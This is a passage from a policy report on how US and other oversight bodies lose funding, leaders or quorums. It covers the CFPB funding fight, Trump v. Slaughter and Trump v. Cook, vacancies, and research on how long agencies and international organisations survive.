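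OMB released part of the money after seven weeks. Nextgov's *Trump administration resumes funding for inspectors general hub after previously blocking it* (2025) reported in November that the council would receive enough to operate until 30 January. The release document, reproduced in OpenOMB's *Inspectors General Council Fund*, shows $4.287 million out of $27.561 million, or about 16% of the fund. No court had ordered the release, and the watchdog groups did not sue until 17 December, so pressure from senior Republicans probably mattered more than legal action. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility v. Office of Management and Budget* lists the case as ongoing.

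The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 is supposed to prevent this. A president who doesn't want to spend money must ask Congress to cancel it, and may hold it back for 45 days of congressional session while Congress decides. GAO reviews these requests and issues legal decisions on suspected violations, as GAO's *Impoundment Control Act* explains. It can also sue to have the money released, but has done so only once, in the 1970s. Private groups may be unable to sue under the act. In September 2025 the Supreme Court let the administration keep withholding about $4 billion in foreign aid because it thought the act probably barred the aid groups' suit. The ruling was preliminary, but it makes cases like the one over the council harder to win.

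Much of that foreign aid was due to expire within days, so the administration only had to wait for it to lapse. OMB could not have eliminated the council's fund by waiting, because that fund never expires.

An oversight office has even less protection if Congress doesn't give it its own budget. In 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed staff at its internal oversight offices. GAO found no unlawful withholding, partly because Congress had given the department one large operating fund and left it to divide the money. The US government's AI testing centre could face the same problem because it is part of a larger agency.

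GAO also complained that OMB had taken its records of released money offline, which made violations harder to detect. A federal judge ordered OMB to restore the records, according to FedScoop's *OMB must make appropriations website public again, judge rules*. Without them, outsiders could not have seen how little of the council's money OMB had released.

### Money voted two years ahead

The Corporation for Public Broadcasting had two of the protections that people often propose for oversight bodies, though it was not one itself. Congress founded it in 1967 as a private non-profit company to pass federal money to public radio and television stations. From the 1970s Congress also voted its budget two years ahead, so that a president or a new majority who disliked a programme could not punish the stations immediately.

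In June 2025 President Trump asked Congress to rescind, or cancel, about $1.1 billion that it had already voted for the corporation for fiscal 2026 and 2027. Congress agreed within seven weeks, with a Senate vote of 51 to 48. The 1974 act was meant to restrain presidents from withholding money, but it also lets the Senate approve such requests by a simple majority, because it exempts them from the usual need for 60 votes to end debate.

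The corporation announced on 1 August that it would wind down. Most of its staff left at the end of September, and its board voted in January 2026 to dissolve it. Stations had been lawfully notified of two years' funding, but then got about ten weeks' notice that they would receive none. Many of them survived on donations and other income. The corporation had almost no income apart from the withdrawn funding, so its private status did not protect it.

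### A director who would not ask

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) enforces consumer law against banks, lenders and debt collectors. Congress created it in 2010, after the financial crisis, and wanted to spare it annual budget negotiations, in which the industry could lobby for cuts. So it funded the bureau through the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, which has its own income from bonds and loans. Each quarter, the Federal Reserve must transfer the amount that the bureau's director determines to be "reasonably necessary", up to a yearly cap. The original cap was 12% of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation.

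Trade groups for payday lenders argued that this arrangement was unconstitutional because Congress itself had to approve the money. The Supreme Court rejected the argument 7–2 in May 2024. Justice Thomas wrote that a law satisfies the Constitution if it identifies a source of public money and what an agency may spend it on. Justice Alito, in dissent, thought Congress had given up its main means of controlling the agency. Opponents then had to change the law or find a way around it, and in 2025 they tried to do both.

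Senate Republicans first proposed using that summer's budget law to lower the cap to zero. The Senate's parliamentarian ruled that this did not qualify for the special budget procedure, which needs only a simple majority. The Republicans settled for 6.5%, which did qualify. The new cap reduced the maximum the bureau could draw in a year by nearly half, from about $823 million to about $446 million at 2025 levels.

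In February 2025 the bureau's own acting director, Russell Vought, went further and requested no money for the following quarter. Vought, who also ran OMB when it closed the inspectors' council, said the bureau's reserves of more than $700 million were excessive. By the autumn those reserves were running down, and he needed another reason not to request money.

By statute, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's money comes from the Federal Reserve's "combined earnings". The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that this meant profits, and the Federal Reserve had been losing money since September 2022. It held bonds bought when interest rates were low, while paying banks higher rates on their deposits (Fortune, 2025). If it earned $100 on its bonds and paid out $110, it would have $100 of revenue but a loss of $10, and on the Justice Department's reading the bureau could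 draw nothing. Russell Vought, the bureau's acting director, asked Congress for money instead, with no assurance that it would agree, according to Goodwin's *Court Rejects DOJ Office of Legal Counsel Funding Theory* (2026). Government lawyers told a court that the bureau would run out of funds in early 2026.

It never did, because the courts acted first. On 30 December 2025 Judge Amy Berman Jackson ruled that "combined earnings" meant "everything the Federal Reserve earns". American Banker's *Vought capitulates to court order, asks for CFPB funding* notes that Vought risked a finding of contempt if he still refused to ask the Fed for money. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's CFPB Seeks $145 Million From Fed Following Court Order* (2026) reported that he requested $145 million for the quarter ten days after the ruling, while stating that he disagreed with it.

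In March 2026 Judge Edward Davila went further and ordered the bureau to keep requesting money, with no end date. He held that the bureau's director had no authority to calculate another institution's earnings. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Federal Judge Rules CFPB Must Continue to Ask Federal Reserve for Funds* (2026), he also pointed out that the government's reading would tend to cut off the bureau's money during economic upheaval, when consumers most needed the bureau.

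The bureau had kept drawing money for more than two years while the Federal Reserve made losses, which weakened the government's argument that "earnings" meant profits. It was also hard to explain why Congress would have made consumer protection depend on interest rates. Still, the government's reading was not absurd, because "earnings" often does mean profits in ordinary business language. A third judge, in Oregon, ruled against the government on 25 September 2026. According to the Office of the Attorney General of Maryland's *Attorney General Brown Announces Win in CFPB Funding Lawsuit*, the court found the refusal unlawful and a violation of the separation of powers.

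Mark Paoletta, who replaced Vought in August, must therefore request the necessary funds. The administration said in May that it would appeal against Davila's ruling, according to Law360's *Rise Economy et al v. Vought et al*. Law360's *Ore. Judge Rejects CFPB Funding Cutoff Theory* calls the refusal to request money a "now-suspended policy". The Federal Reserve has also returned to profit, which weakens the government's case even on its own definition.

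The orders do not ensure that the bureau gets enough money or uses what it has. Davila told the director to request the amount the director considers reasonably necessary, so a director who wants a small bureau can request a small sum. In February 2025, when the reserves were still full, Vought told the staff to stop nearly all their work.

Both parties now want Congress to settle the dispute, but they want opposite outcomes. In June 2026, all 11 Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee backed a bill to restore the bureau's funding and guarantee it in future (Berry, 2026, *Senate Dems introduce bill to fully restore CFPB funding*). The following month, Vought urged a House panel to further limit the bureau's money and powers (Law360, *'Bind Our Agency'*). The president could veto the Democrats' bill even if both chambers passed it.

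### Which source of money protects best?

Congress took longer than the executive to cut funding, but its cuts lasted. OTA and the broadcasting corporation never recovered, and no court could help them. The inspectors' council lost all its funding overnight and recovered some of it within seven weeks. The bureau came within weeks of running out of money, but kept its funding because a statute entitled it to the money and a court enforced the statute.

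| Source of money | Example | What it protects against | Move that defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual vote | OTA | Very little | The legislature votes nothing, or the same sum every year |
| Multi-year money | Inspectors' council, broadcasting corporation | A late or missed vote | The legislature cancels it, or the executive does not release it |
| Industry fees | Bank regulators | Cuts to the general budget | The legislature caps the fees, or the payers move to another regulator |
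| Draw on another institution | CFPB | A missed vote, and a refusal by the budget office to release money | The body's head does not ask, or the legislature lowers the cap |
| Endowment | Meta's Oversight Board | Any later vote | The founder makes it too small to last, or opponents gain control of the trustees |

Fees protect a body only if it can spend them without permission. The Securities and Exchange Commission collects enough in fees to cover its costs, but Congress still decides each year how much it may spend. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, can spend the fees it charges them without yearly approval from Congress.

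Fees also give the companies that pay them influence, especially if there are few of them or they can choose their regulator. In 2007 Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, switched from the Comptroller to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for being more lenient. Another lender, Washington Mutual, supplied 12% to 15% of the thrift office's revenue in the years before the lender collapsed in 2008. Congress abolished the thrift office in 2010. A regulator of advanced AI would have even fewer companies to charge.

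Drawing money from another institution held up best among the funding arrangements that opponents attacked, though one case is weak evidence. Its weak point was that the money had to be requested. If the law had required the Federal Reserve to transfer a fixed sum every quarter, Vought could not have blocked the money by declining to request it, although Congress could still have lowered the amount.

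An endowment avoids repeated funding votes but requires a large sum at the start. A fund that spent 4% a year would have needed about $530 million to cover OTA's last full budget of $21.3 million. Few legislatures would hand over 25 years of a body's budget at once, and a later one could try to take back whatever remained. Meta, the owner of Facebook, set up a similar but smaller fund for the Oversight Board, which reviews its decisions about what users may post. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust in 2019 and added $150 million in 2022. It can't withdraw that money, but the board spends the capital as well as the income, so the board will eventually need more money from Meta.

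## Can the law protect the people who run an oversight body?

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had a secure source of money, but its acting director declined to draw on it. President Trump could put him in charge because the Supreme Court had ruled in 2020 that a president may dismiss the bureau's director at will, although Congress had allowed dismissal only for stated causes. In June 2026 the Court struck down the same protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and its reasoning covers most other commissions. The law offers even less help with empty seats, because courts almost never order a president to nominate someone or the Senate to vote.

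### Humphrey's Executor

In 1933 President Roosevelt dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative Republican, from the FTC. Humphrey was two years into a seven-year term, and the law allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Roosevelt alleged none of these. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935).

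In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Court had held that a president could dismiss a postmaster without the Senate's consent, and had suggested that he could dismiss any executive officer. In Humphrey's case a unanimous Court made an exception. It reasoned that a postmaster only helps the president carry out the law, whereas the FTC wrote reports for Congress, advised judges on remedies in competition cases and worked out what a general ban on unfair competition meant in practice. The Court called this work "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial", and concluded that the commissioners answered to Congress and the courts. It added that people who can be dismissed at someone's pleasure can't be relied on to resist that person's wishes.

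Congress took the ruling in Humphrey's Executor as permission to protect commissioners from removal, and within weeks the House added that protection to the bill creating the National Labor Relations Board. But Humphrey had died, so his estate could win only back pay, and the ruling left open whether a court could reinstate a dismissed commissioner.

### Trump v. Slaughter

In March 2025 President Trump removed two Democrats from the FTC, including Rebecca Slaughter. She sued, and on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her six to three and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

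In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), Chief Justice Roberts's majority opinion for the Supreme Court starts from the clause that gives "the executive Power" to a single president. Roberts reasons that a president needs subordinates to carry out the laws, and that voters can't fairly hold him responsible for what those subordinates do unless he can remove them. He argues that the First Congress settled the question of removal in 1789, when it created the first departments and accepted that the Constitution itself gives the president this power. He concludes that Congress can't restrict it.

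Today the FTC makes rules with the force of law, decides cases in-house and sues companies, under some 80 statutes. Roberts considers all of this executive work, so he thinks the 1935 description no longer fits, if it ever did. He adds that shielding a commission from the president doesn't free it from politics, because it usually becomes more dependent on Congress.

Justice Sotomayor, who wrote the dissent, replies that the Constitution doesn't mention a presidential power of removal. She argues that the House in 1789 debated whether the president could dismiss officers at all, and did not consider whether Congress could set conditions. She points to early bodies such as the Sinking Fund Commission, which managed the national debt and included the chief justice. Roberts answers that the president could have removed any member from the commission. Sotomayor accepts that accountability to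 the president is valuable, but says that continuity and impartiality are too, and that elected politicians should decide how to balance them. Presidents also have other influence over commissions, since they often choose the chair and help set the budget.

The dissent is most persuasive on practical effects. A statute can still limit one party to three of five commissioners, but a president can now comply by dismissing the other party's members and nominating nobody to replace them. A fixed term still limits how long a commissioner can serve, but the president can now end it early.

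Justice Gorsuch joined the majority but worries about the result. Congress gave commissions the power to write rules and judge disputes on the assumption that presidents would not control them, and now presidents do. A president would probably veto a law taking back those powers, so Congress would need two-thirds of each chamber to reverse a grant it made by simple majority. Gorsuch wants the courts to limit the powers instead. He also notes that the statutes of the Federal Election Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission never contained formal removal protection, so the two agencies' independence rested on custom.

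The Court formally decided only the FTC's case, but the Congressional Research Service expects, in *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), that the president can now remove members of dozens of commissions without cause. The paper lists several open questions, including the status of special courts such as the Tax Court, lower-ranking officers appointed by an agency's head, and possibly the job protection of ordinary civil servants. Civil servants' protection matters most to a technical body, which depends more on its career staff than on its leader.

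### Why the Federal Reserve kept its protection

On the same day, the Court ruled by five votes to four that Lisa Cook could stay on the Federal Reserve's board while she fought her dismissal. President Trump had tried to dismiss her in August 2025 over alleged mortgage fraud. No president had previously tried to dismiss a governor in the central bank's 111-year history.

The law lets a president remove a Federal Reserve governor "for cause". In the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026), Roberts held that courts can review whether a cause is good enough, and that a governor must see the evidence and have a chance to answer it before being removed. The Court did not accept the president's social media post that "Cook must resign, now!!!" as a hearing. It did not decide whether Cook did anything wrong, and the president may try again to remove her using a proper procedure.

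Roberts based the different treatment mainly on history. The First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816, answered largely to private shareholders. The founders wanted to keep politicians from manipulating the currency, and Roberts sees the Federal Reserve as following in that tradition. The government had not challenged the governors' protection. Justice Kavanaugh added that leaving the question open could cause turmoil in the American and world economies.

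The two rulings are hard to reconcile, and only Roberts and Kavanaugh were in both majorities. The Federal Reserve also regulates banks and can seek large penalties, which looks much like the executive work that led the Court to end the FTC's protection. Justice Barrett, who joined the majority in *Slaughter*, dissented in *Cook* and saw "serious tension" between the two, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026).

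Other bodies will struggle to use the exception. An agency that tests AI models has no eighteenth-century predecessor to cite. Congress probably can't protect such an agency by placing it inside the Federal Reserve either, because the Court said in a footnote that it was not approving new regulatory powers with only a weak link to monetary policy.

### Gwynne Wilcox's lawsuit

Gwynne Wilcox's case shows that removal protection could fail even while *Humphrey's Executor* was still law. Her term on the labour board ran until August 2028. President Trump dismissed her on 27 January 2025 without alleging neglect of duty or malfeasance, the only grounds the statute allows, according to HCAMag's *D.C. Circuit rules presidents may remove NLRB, MSPB leaders at will*.

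A federal judge reinstated Wilcox on 6 March. An appeals panel suspended that order on 28 March, the full appeals court restored it on 7 April, and Roberts suspended it again two days later. She was back at work for less than four weeks in total. In May the Supreme Court kept her out for the rest of the lawsuit. It reasoned that the government risked more harm if a dismissed officer kept using executive power than the officer did if she could not perform her duties. The court's comparison left out the workers and employers whose cases were waiting because the board had no quorum.

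In December 2025 an appeals panel held that Wilcox's protection from removal was unconstitutional, as was that of Merit Systems Protection Board members, according to the National Law Review. The full court declined to rehear the case in January, according to the law firm Proskauer. Her lawyers took it to the Supreme Court two days before the *Slaughter* ruling, in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Gupta, Wessler and colleagues, 2026). In August the justices asked the government to respond, according to the docket of *Wilcox v. Trump* (Supreme Court, 2026). Her best remaining argument is probably that the labour board mainly decides cases, since *Slaughter* left open the status of some officials who do that. But the board has already regained its quorum without her, so a victory would come too late to prevent the halt.

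What happened during a lawsuit often mattered more than the final judgment:

| Official | Body | Dismissed | In office during the lawsuit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gwynne Wilcox | National Labor Relations Board | January 2025 | For less than four weeks |
| Rebecca Slaughter | Federal Trade Commission | March 2025 | Only briefly |
| Shira Perlmutter | US Copyright Office | May 2025 | Yes, from September 2025 |
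| Lisa Cook | Federal Reserve | August 2025 | Yes |

Perlmutter's office is part of the Library of Congress. The Supreme Court let her stay for now but said this was not a ruling on the merits.

### Courts do not fill empty seats

A dismissed official can sue over the dismissal, but if a president nominates nobody, usually no one has a clear right to the seat. In *Marbury v. Madison* (1803), the Supreme Court described a nomination as "completely voluntary", and judges have been very reluctant to order presidents to perform acts that involve choice. An order to nominate would also achieve little, because the president could comply by naming someone the Senate was sure to reject.

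The Senate is just as hard to sue. The Constitution lets each chamber set its own rules, and courts don't tell it when to vote. In 2016 a New Mexico lawyer sued to force a vote on Merrick Garland, President Obama's nominee to the Supreme Court. A federal judge dismissed the case because the delay had not injured the lawyer in any way that a court could recognise.

Acting officials can't fill vacancies on most boards. The 1998 law on acting officials lets a president choose the departed official's deputy, a senior employee of the agency or someone the Senate has confirmed for another job, but it excludes most multi-member boards. This is understandable, because a president who could name acting commissioners could fill a board with allies without asking the Senate, and party limits and staggered terms would have little effect. A body with a single head lacks this safeguard, so a hostile president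 can install a new leader almost immediately.

Recess appointments, made while the Senate is away, once gave presidents another way to fill seats. In January 2012 President Obama used them to put three members on the labour board during a three-day break between brief sessions at which the Senate planned to do no business. A bottling company that had lost a case before the board challenged the appointments, and in *NLRB v. Noel Canning* (2014) the Supreme Court unanimously found them invalid. It held that presidents can make recess appointments during breaks in the middle of a session, but that a break of less than ten days is ordinarily too short. It also held that the Senate is in session when it says it is, as long as its own rules allow it to do business then.

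The Senate can therefore block recess appointments by having one senator open and close a meeting every few days. The House can force the Senate to hold these meetings, because neither chamber may adjourn for more than three days without the other's consent. This mostly hurts presidents who want to keep a board running despite a hostile Senate, since a president who wants the board to stop has no reason to make recess appointments.

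### Why Congress can't appoint the members itself

In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), which stopped congressional leaders from choosing members of the Federal Election Commission, the Supreme Court held that anyone with "significant authority" under federal law is an officer of the United States. Under the Constitution, the president nominates senior officers and the Senate confirms them. Congress may let the president alone, a court or the head of a department appoint "inferior" officers, who work under someone else's supervision, but it can't appoint either kind of officer itself.

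*Buckley* also limits default appointments, so a statute can't let the chief justice pick a senior commissioner if the president misses a deadline, though it could do something similar for an inferior officer. Such a rule already exists for US attorneys, the chief federal prosecutors in each district. If an interim appointment runs out after 120 days, the district's judges may choose a replacement. But a default appointment achieves little if the person who failed to appoint can dismiss the appointee. In July 2025 the judges in New Jersey chose a replacement, and the attorney general dismissed their choice the same day.

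### What a US legislator can still try

*Buckley* left Congress free to appoint people who only investigate and report. *Slaughter* repeats the point, with Roberts writing that Congress may create independent agencies "to assist it with its functions". Such an agency would suit the work of most AI safety institutes, which only test and advise. Congress already has one in the Congressional Budget Office, whose director is appointed by congressional leaders. A similar body for AI would be fairly safe from the president, but it could not compel a company to do anything, and Congress could defund it, as it did the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995.

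GAO, Congress's auditor, is a less secure model than it looks. Its head, the comptroller general, serves a 15-year term, and only Congress can remove him. The Supreme Court held in 1986 that an officer whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws. GAO can still audit and report, but its power to sue over withheld money is in doubt, because *Slaughter* treats the decision to go to court on the government's behalf as executive. *Trump Nominates a Loyalist to Key Watchdog Role* (Rosenberg, 2026) notes that the 2025 ruling on foreign aid suggested only GAO may be able to bring such suits, so if GAO cannot, perhaps nobody can.

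The president also nominates the comptroller general. On 16 November 2026 he chose Eric Ueland, a deputy director of the White House budget office. GAO reviews that office's decisions to withhold money. A Senate committee aide said the choice bypassed the bipartisan process through which Congress helps pick GAO's head (Heckman, 2026, *Trump's GAO pick was a done deal before Congress got a say*). Ueland has promised to oversee the administration he served, and said "I'm not here as a plant" (Heckman and Newhouse, 2026, *'I'm not here as a plant.'*). A committee advanced his nomination on 1 December. *Trump's GAO pick advanced by committee* (Heckman, 2026) reports that Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican, is keeping Ueland out of the Senate's block vote on nominees. Democrats will control the Senate from January, and their leader has promised a bipartisan search if the nomination fails before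 then, according to *Trump's pick to run GAO faces confirmation hurdles in lame-duck Congress* (Heckman, 2026). If the Senate confirms Ueland, the long term that was meant to protect GAO from presidents would protect this president's choice until about 2041.

Legislators can also place duties on an agency instead of protecting its head. For example, a law could require an agency to publish each test report within 60 days, whoever is in charge. The Congressional Research Service observes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural rules of this kind. Courts can order an agency to take a specific step that a statute requires, but they won't supervise how well it does its job, so a duty to publish within 60 days is far easier to enforce than a duty to monitor risks. It is less clear who could sue. Someone legally entitled to a report can reasonably claim to be injured when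 it isn't published, but the Supreme Court has become stricter about such claims. A hostile director could also comply by publishing very little.

The Congressional Research Service also suggests quorum rules, and voting rules that require support from the minority party. These would stop a president from using a commission single-handedly. But after *Slaughter*, a president can dismiss members until a commission lacks its fixed quorum, so the same rules make a commission easier to halt.

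A president can't dismiss state officials, and *Buckley* doesn't bind the states. In California, for instance, the governor picks two of the privacy agency's five board members, and the attorney general and the leaders of the two legislative chambers pick one each, so no single official can empty the board by declining to appoint. The main legal risk is that federal law overrides state law where the two conflict or where Congress has reserved the whole field for federal law, as the labour board argued against New York and California. State politicians can also neglect their own agencies.

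The president has less power over private bodies. *Slaughter* mentions the Boy Scouts and Georgetown University as organisations that Congress chartered without giving them government power. A private auditor that only publishes findings should be legally secure, but its position is less certain if a law makes its decisions binding. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that the private body that polices US stockbrokers probably could not expel a firm before the government had reviewed the decision. If the government also appoints a private body's board, judges may treat the body as part of the government and apply the rules on appointment and removal.

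### Spain's judicial council

Members of Spain's General Council of the Judiciary stayed on for years after their term ended because nobody replaced them. The council appoints senior judges and disciplines judges. Parliament chooses its 20 members for five-year terms, and each choice needs a three-fifths vote in one chamber, so the two largest parties normally have to agree. The council's term ended in December 2018, but the Socialist government and the conservative People's Party did not agree on new members until June 2024.

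Holdover kept the old members in office, so the council did not lose its quorum. But they had been appointed in 2013, when the People's Party had a majority in parliament, and most were conservatives. As long as they could go on appointing senior judges, the party had little reason to stop blocking their replacement.

In March 2021 the governing parties passed a law that barred a council with an expired term from making senior appointments. It was meant to end that advantage, but no deal came for another three years. Meanwhile nobody could replace judges who retired, and nearly a third of the Supreme Court's seats became empty. In 2022 parliament gave the council back one power, to choose two Constitutional Court judges, because the government wanted to fill two seats of its own on that court at the same time. The Constitutional Court upheld the 2021 law in 2023.

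The parties finally reached an agreement in Brussels, with the European Commission mediating, and each side proposed ten of the 20 new members.

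## What do the statistics say about vacancies and institutional survival?

Case studies like those of the labour board and the WTO explain how a body stops working, but most are about bodies that got into trouble. Finding out how common long vacancies are, or whether some designs last longer than others, requires data on many bodies, including those where nothing went wrong. Researchers have collected such data on senior US posts, US agencies and international organisations, but they rarely looked at quorums, so their results are only indirect evidence about paralysis.

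### How long senior US posts stay empty

Anne Joseph O'Connell, a law professor at Stanford, has done much of the counting. She treats a post as vacant whenever it has no Senate-confirmed or recess appointee, even if an acting official is doing the job. In 2025 she reviewed the main counts for the Center for Effective Government:

| Senate-confirmed posts | Period | Share vacant |
|---|---|---|
| Cabinet departments and agencies with a single head | 1977 to 2005 | 15% to 25% |
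| Over 400 posts in the same kinds of agency | 1989 to 2013 | 21% |
| Departments of Commerce and of Health and Human Services | 1989 to 2009 | More than 20% |
| Cabinet departments, counted yearly | 1977 to 2016 | Nearly 20% |

The counts agree well, though they overlap and so aren't fully independent. Inspectors general, who do oversight work, fared worse than most. Between fiscal 2007 and 2016, 11 of 32 inspector general posts had vacancies of more than three years, and only six had no vacancies.

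Appointments have also become slower. The delay in confirming successful nominees rose from 56 days under President Reagan to 112 under President Obama and 117 in President Trump's first term, according to Good Authority's *The Biden administration still has a lot of vacant positions*, also by O'Connell. Some posts never get a nominee at all. Over four years, George W. Bush nominated nobody for 13% of vacant posts, Obama for 15% and Trump for 26%. (Trump began his second term much faster, with about six times as many nominations by the end of March.)

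This research mostly leaves out boards and commissions, a weakness O'Connell points out. Ostrander (2015), in *Why US Senators obstruct some executive agency nominations over others*, comes closer to covering them. He examined more than 8,000 nominations over 25 years and found an average wait of 120 days, with some of more than 400. Senators often held up nominees to important agencies that get little public attention, such as the Federal Election Commission. But a study of nominations can't detect a president's failure to make any, which was the election commission's main problem for most of 2025.

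### Are the vacancies deliberate?

Kinane (2021) argues in *Control without Confirmation* that presidents leave some posts empty on purpose. She recorded vacancies in 15 executive departments from 1977 to 2016. Her theory is that a president who wants an office to do less can leave its top post empty, while one who wants it to do more can install an interim official without waiting for the Senate. The data fit the second part of this theory, as interim appointees were more likely in posts that could do a lot to advance an expansion the president wanted.

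In a summary of her research for the USC Bedrosian Center, Kinane adds that nearly 40% of the vacancies reported to Congress's auditor between 1996 and 2016 were not followed by a nomination. Interim officials filled 60% of those posts, so about 16% of all reported vacancies had neither a nominee nor an interim official.

Kinane can only infer presidents' motives from their actions. Some of the pattern may arise because important offices need someone in charge, so any president will find stand-ins for them sooner. Her theory also needs adjusting for commissions, because they can rarely have interim members.

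Other evidence suggests that the Senate also prolongs vacancies. The Center for Presidential Transition (2024) looked at 83 posts that had been vacant on average 76% of the time since the first Trump administration began. President Biden nominated someone for 70 of them and Trump for 71, but the Senate confirmed nobody for 27% of Biden's 70 and 35% of Trump's 71. The centre chose these posts because they were so often empty, so the percentages don't apply to posts in general, but they show that a long vacancy can persist even when a president tries to fill the post.

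### Do vacancies make agencies work worse?

Mendelson (2015), in *The Uncertain Effects of Senate Confirmation Delays in the Agencies*, doubts that delay is as harmful as critics assume. Most delays affect assistant secretaries, not department heads, so an agency's formal functions rarely stop. Career staff also do much of the work on new rules. A career official who stands in for a missing appointee may know more about enforcement than the eventual nominee, and these temporary roles may make experienced staff more willing to stay. Mendelson accepts that delays also deprive agencies of resources and increase turnover among managers. O'Connell (2009), in *Vacant Offices*, found that vacancies cause inaction and confusion but can sometimes improve an agency's performance.

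Much of this argument depends on somebody standing in, so it doesn't carry over to a commission without a quorum.

*Do Vacancies Hurt Federal Agency Performance?* (Piper and Lewis, 2022) uses a 2020 survey in which federal executives rated how well their own agency carried out its mission, on a scale from 1 to 5. It compares the average rating for each of 77 agencies with the number of months the agency had lacked a confirmed head since January 2017. Each year of vacancy went with a rating 0.07 to 0.13 points lower. If the post had been vacant for all 42 months, the rating was 0.25 to 0.46 points lower.

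The paper describes that last effect as about one standard deviation, a common measure of how widely scores are spread. The standard deviation was 0.49, so this description fits the top of the range, but the bottom is only about half as large. Frequent changes of leader made no clear difference. Executives in agencies with long vacancies also reported less investment in the future, lower morale and less help from political appointees and congressional committees.

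Only 9.1% of the executives completed the survey, and those who did were rating their own work. The survey ran only once, so it can't show whether ratings fell after a post became vacant. Poor performance may instead cause vacancies, if good candidates avoid troubled agencies. Piper and Lewis controlled for the skill of each agency's workforce under Obama, which helps. But they calculate that an unmeasured factor explaining just over 5% of the remaining variation in both vacancies and ratings would make the result statistically indistinguishable from zero.

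*Measuring the Impact of Appointee Vacancies on US Federal Agency Performance* (Richardson, Piper and Lewis, 2025) deals with the problem of executives rating their own agencies. It uses the same survey, but takes the ratings that executives gave to other agencies, mostly ones they worked with. Across 125 agencies, a two-year vacancy was associated with a score about a third of a standard deviation lower. The result was slightly stronger without the agencies that Republicans and Democrats rated very differently, so party loyalty doesn't explain it. Because the data come from the same survey in the same year, this isn't an independent replication.

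Each further year of vacancy also seems to do less harm. Richardson and colleagues fitted a curve in which *m* months of vacancy change the score by about −0.029*m* + 0.0004*m*². The first year therefore lowers the score by about 0.29 points and the second by about 0.18, while the third lowers it very little. They suggest that staff and outsiders eventually stop waiting for a new head and treat the acting one as permanent. That seems unlikely on a board without a quorum, because it has no acting members.

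Neither study would reliably detect that kind of failure, because for commissions both counted only the months without a chair. The election commission had a chair in spring 2026, a year after it lost its quorum, so it might have had no vacancy by this measure.

### Which US agencies die?

Researchers studying survival usually estimate a hazard rate, the probability that an agency existing at the start of a period will end during it. If 100 agencies exist on 1 January and four have ended by 31 December, the hazard is 4% a year. With a constant yearly hazard of *h*, the share that survives *t* years is (1 − *h*)^*t*. Researchers prefer this to an average lifespan because many agencies still exist when a study ends, and nobody knows how long they will last.

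David Lewis, who worked on both vacancy studies, had earlier examined the agencies that the US government created between 1946 and 1997. *Confronting the Myth of Agency Immortality* (Lewis, 2002) found that 62% of them no longer existed by the end of that period, and that a change of party or president was one of the main causes. If the average agency had been at risk for 25 years, roughly 4% of the remaining agencies would have disappeared each year.

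The political scientist Herbert Kaufman reached a very different result in 1976. He traced 175 agencies that existed in 1923 and found that 148 still existed 50 years later, which means only about 0.3% ended each year. Kaufman looked only at agencies within cabinet departments, and many of them had already lasted decades. Lewis counted more kinds of agency, but he also treated an agency as ended if it had changed both its name and its function. Some of the endings he counted were therefore closer to reorganisations, and the true rate is probably somewhere between the two.

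Among the agencies created after 1946, the hazard of termination first rose with age and then fell, perhaps because politicians need time to learn what an agency does before deciding to end it.

Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, also estimated that agencies insulated from the president had a significantly longer expected life. Insulation meant features such as a place outside the cabinet departments, a board instead of a single head, and fixed terms. An insulated agency was less likely to end in a given year than an otherwise similar one without insulation. As a hypothetical example, if insulation halved the annual risk of ending from 4% to 2%, two-thirds of insulated agencies would last 20 years, compared with 44% of the others.

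Lewis saw this as a problem. If the agencies that presidents control least also last longest, each new president inherits a government that is harder to manage.

In Britain, ministers can usually close an agency without facing opposition from a separately elected chamber. Between 1989 and 2012, they tended to close executive agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially those that attracted a lot of media attention. Agencies that met their performance targets were no less likely to be closed than those that missed them, but agencies that depended less on the central budget were somewhat less likely to be closed. Closing an agency doesn't necessarily end its work, since another body may take over the policy. Greasley and Hanretty (2016) draw this distinction in their own study of agency terminations.

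### Which international organisations die?

In *Death of international organizations*, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018) studied intergovernmental organisations founded since 1815 and found that more than a third had ceased to exist. A later count puts the figure at 218 of 561, or 39%. Organisations with many and varied members were more likely to survive. Her *What Kills International Organizations?* (2021) identifies outside shocks as a leading reason that organisations end.

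A large and varied membership doesn't necessarily help an organisation work, though. The WTO has more than 160 members, which makes it hard to dissolve, but any one of them can block an appointment.

In *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, Gray (2018) studied international economic organisations since 1950 and classed about 52% as alive and functioning, 10% as essentially dead and 38% as "zombies", which still exist but make little progress towards their goals. If those proportions hold more widely, a study that records only deaths misses most of the failures. Gray found that organisations were more likely to stay active if their secretariats, the permanent staff, could attract talented people and make policy with some independence.

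In a more recent policy brief for the United Nations University, Gray proposes comparing an organisation's meetings and activities with its past record. This could distinguish a temporary lull from a real decline, but it might miss a failure in one part of a busy organisation, such as the WTO's empty Appellate Body.

In a survival analysis of 150 organisations between 1815 and 2014, Debre and Dijkstra (2020) also found that staff mattered: the size of the secretariat was the only factor that significantly predicted whether an organisation died. They argue that a large staff can cope better with outside pressure. Cause and effect are hard to separate, because governments also pay for more staff in organisations they value and intend to keep. The result is also hard to reconcile with Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's finding about membership, though her sample was much larger and the two studies may have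 measured membership differently.

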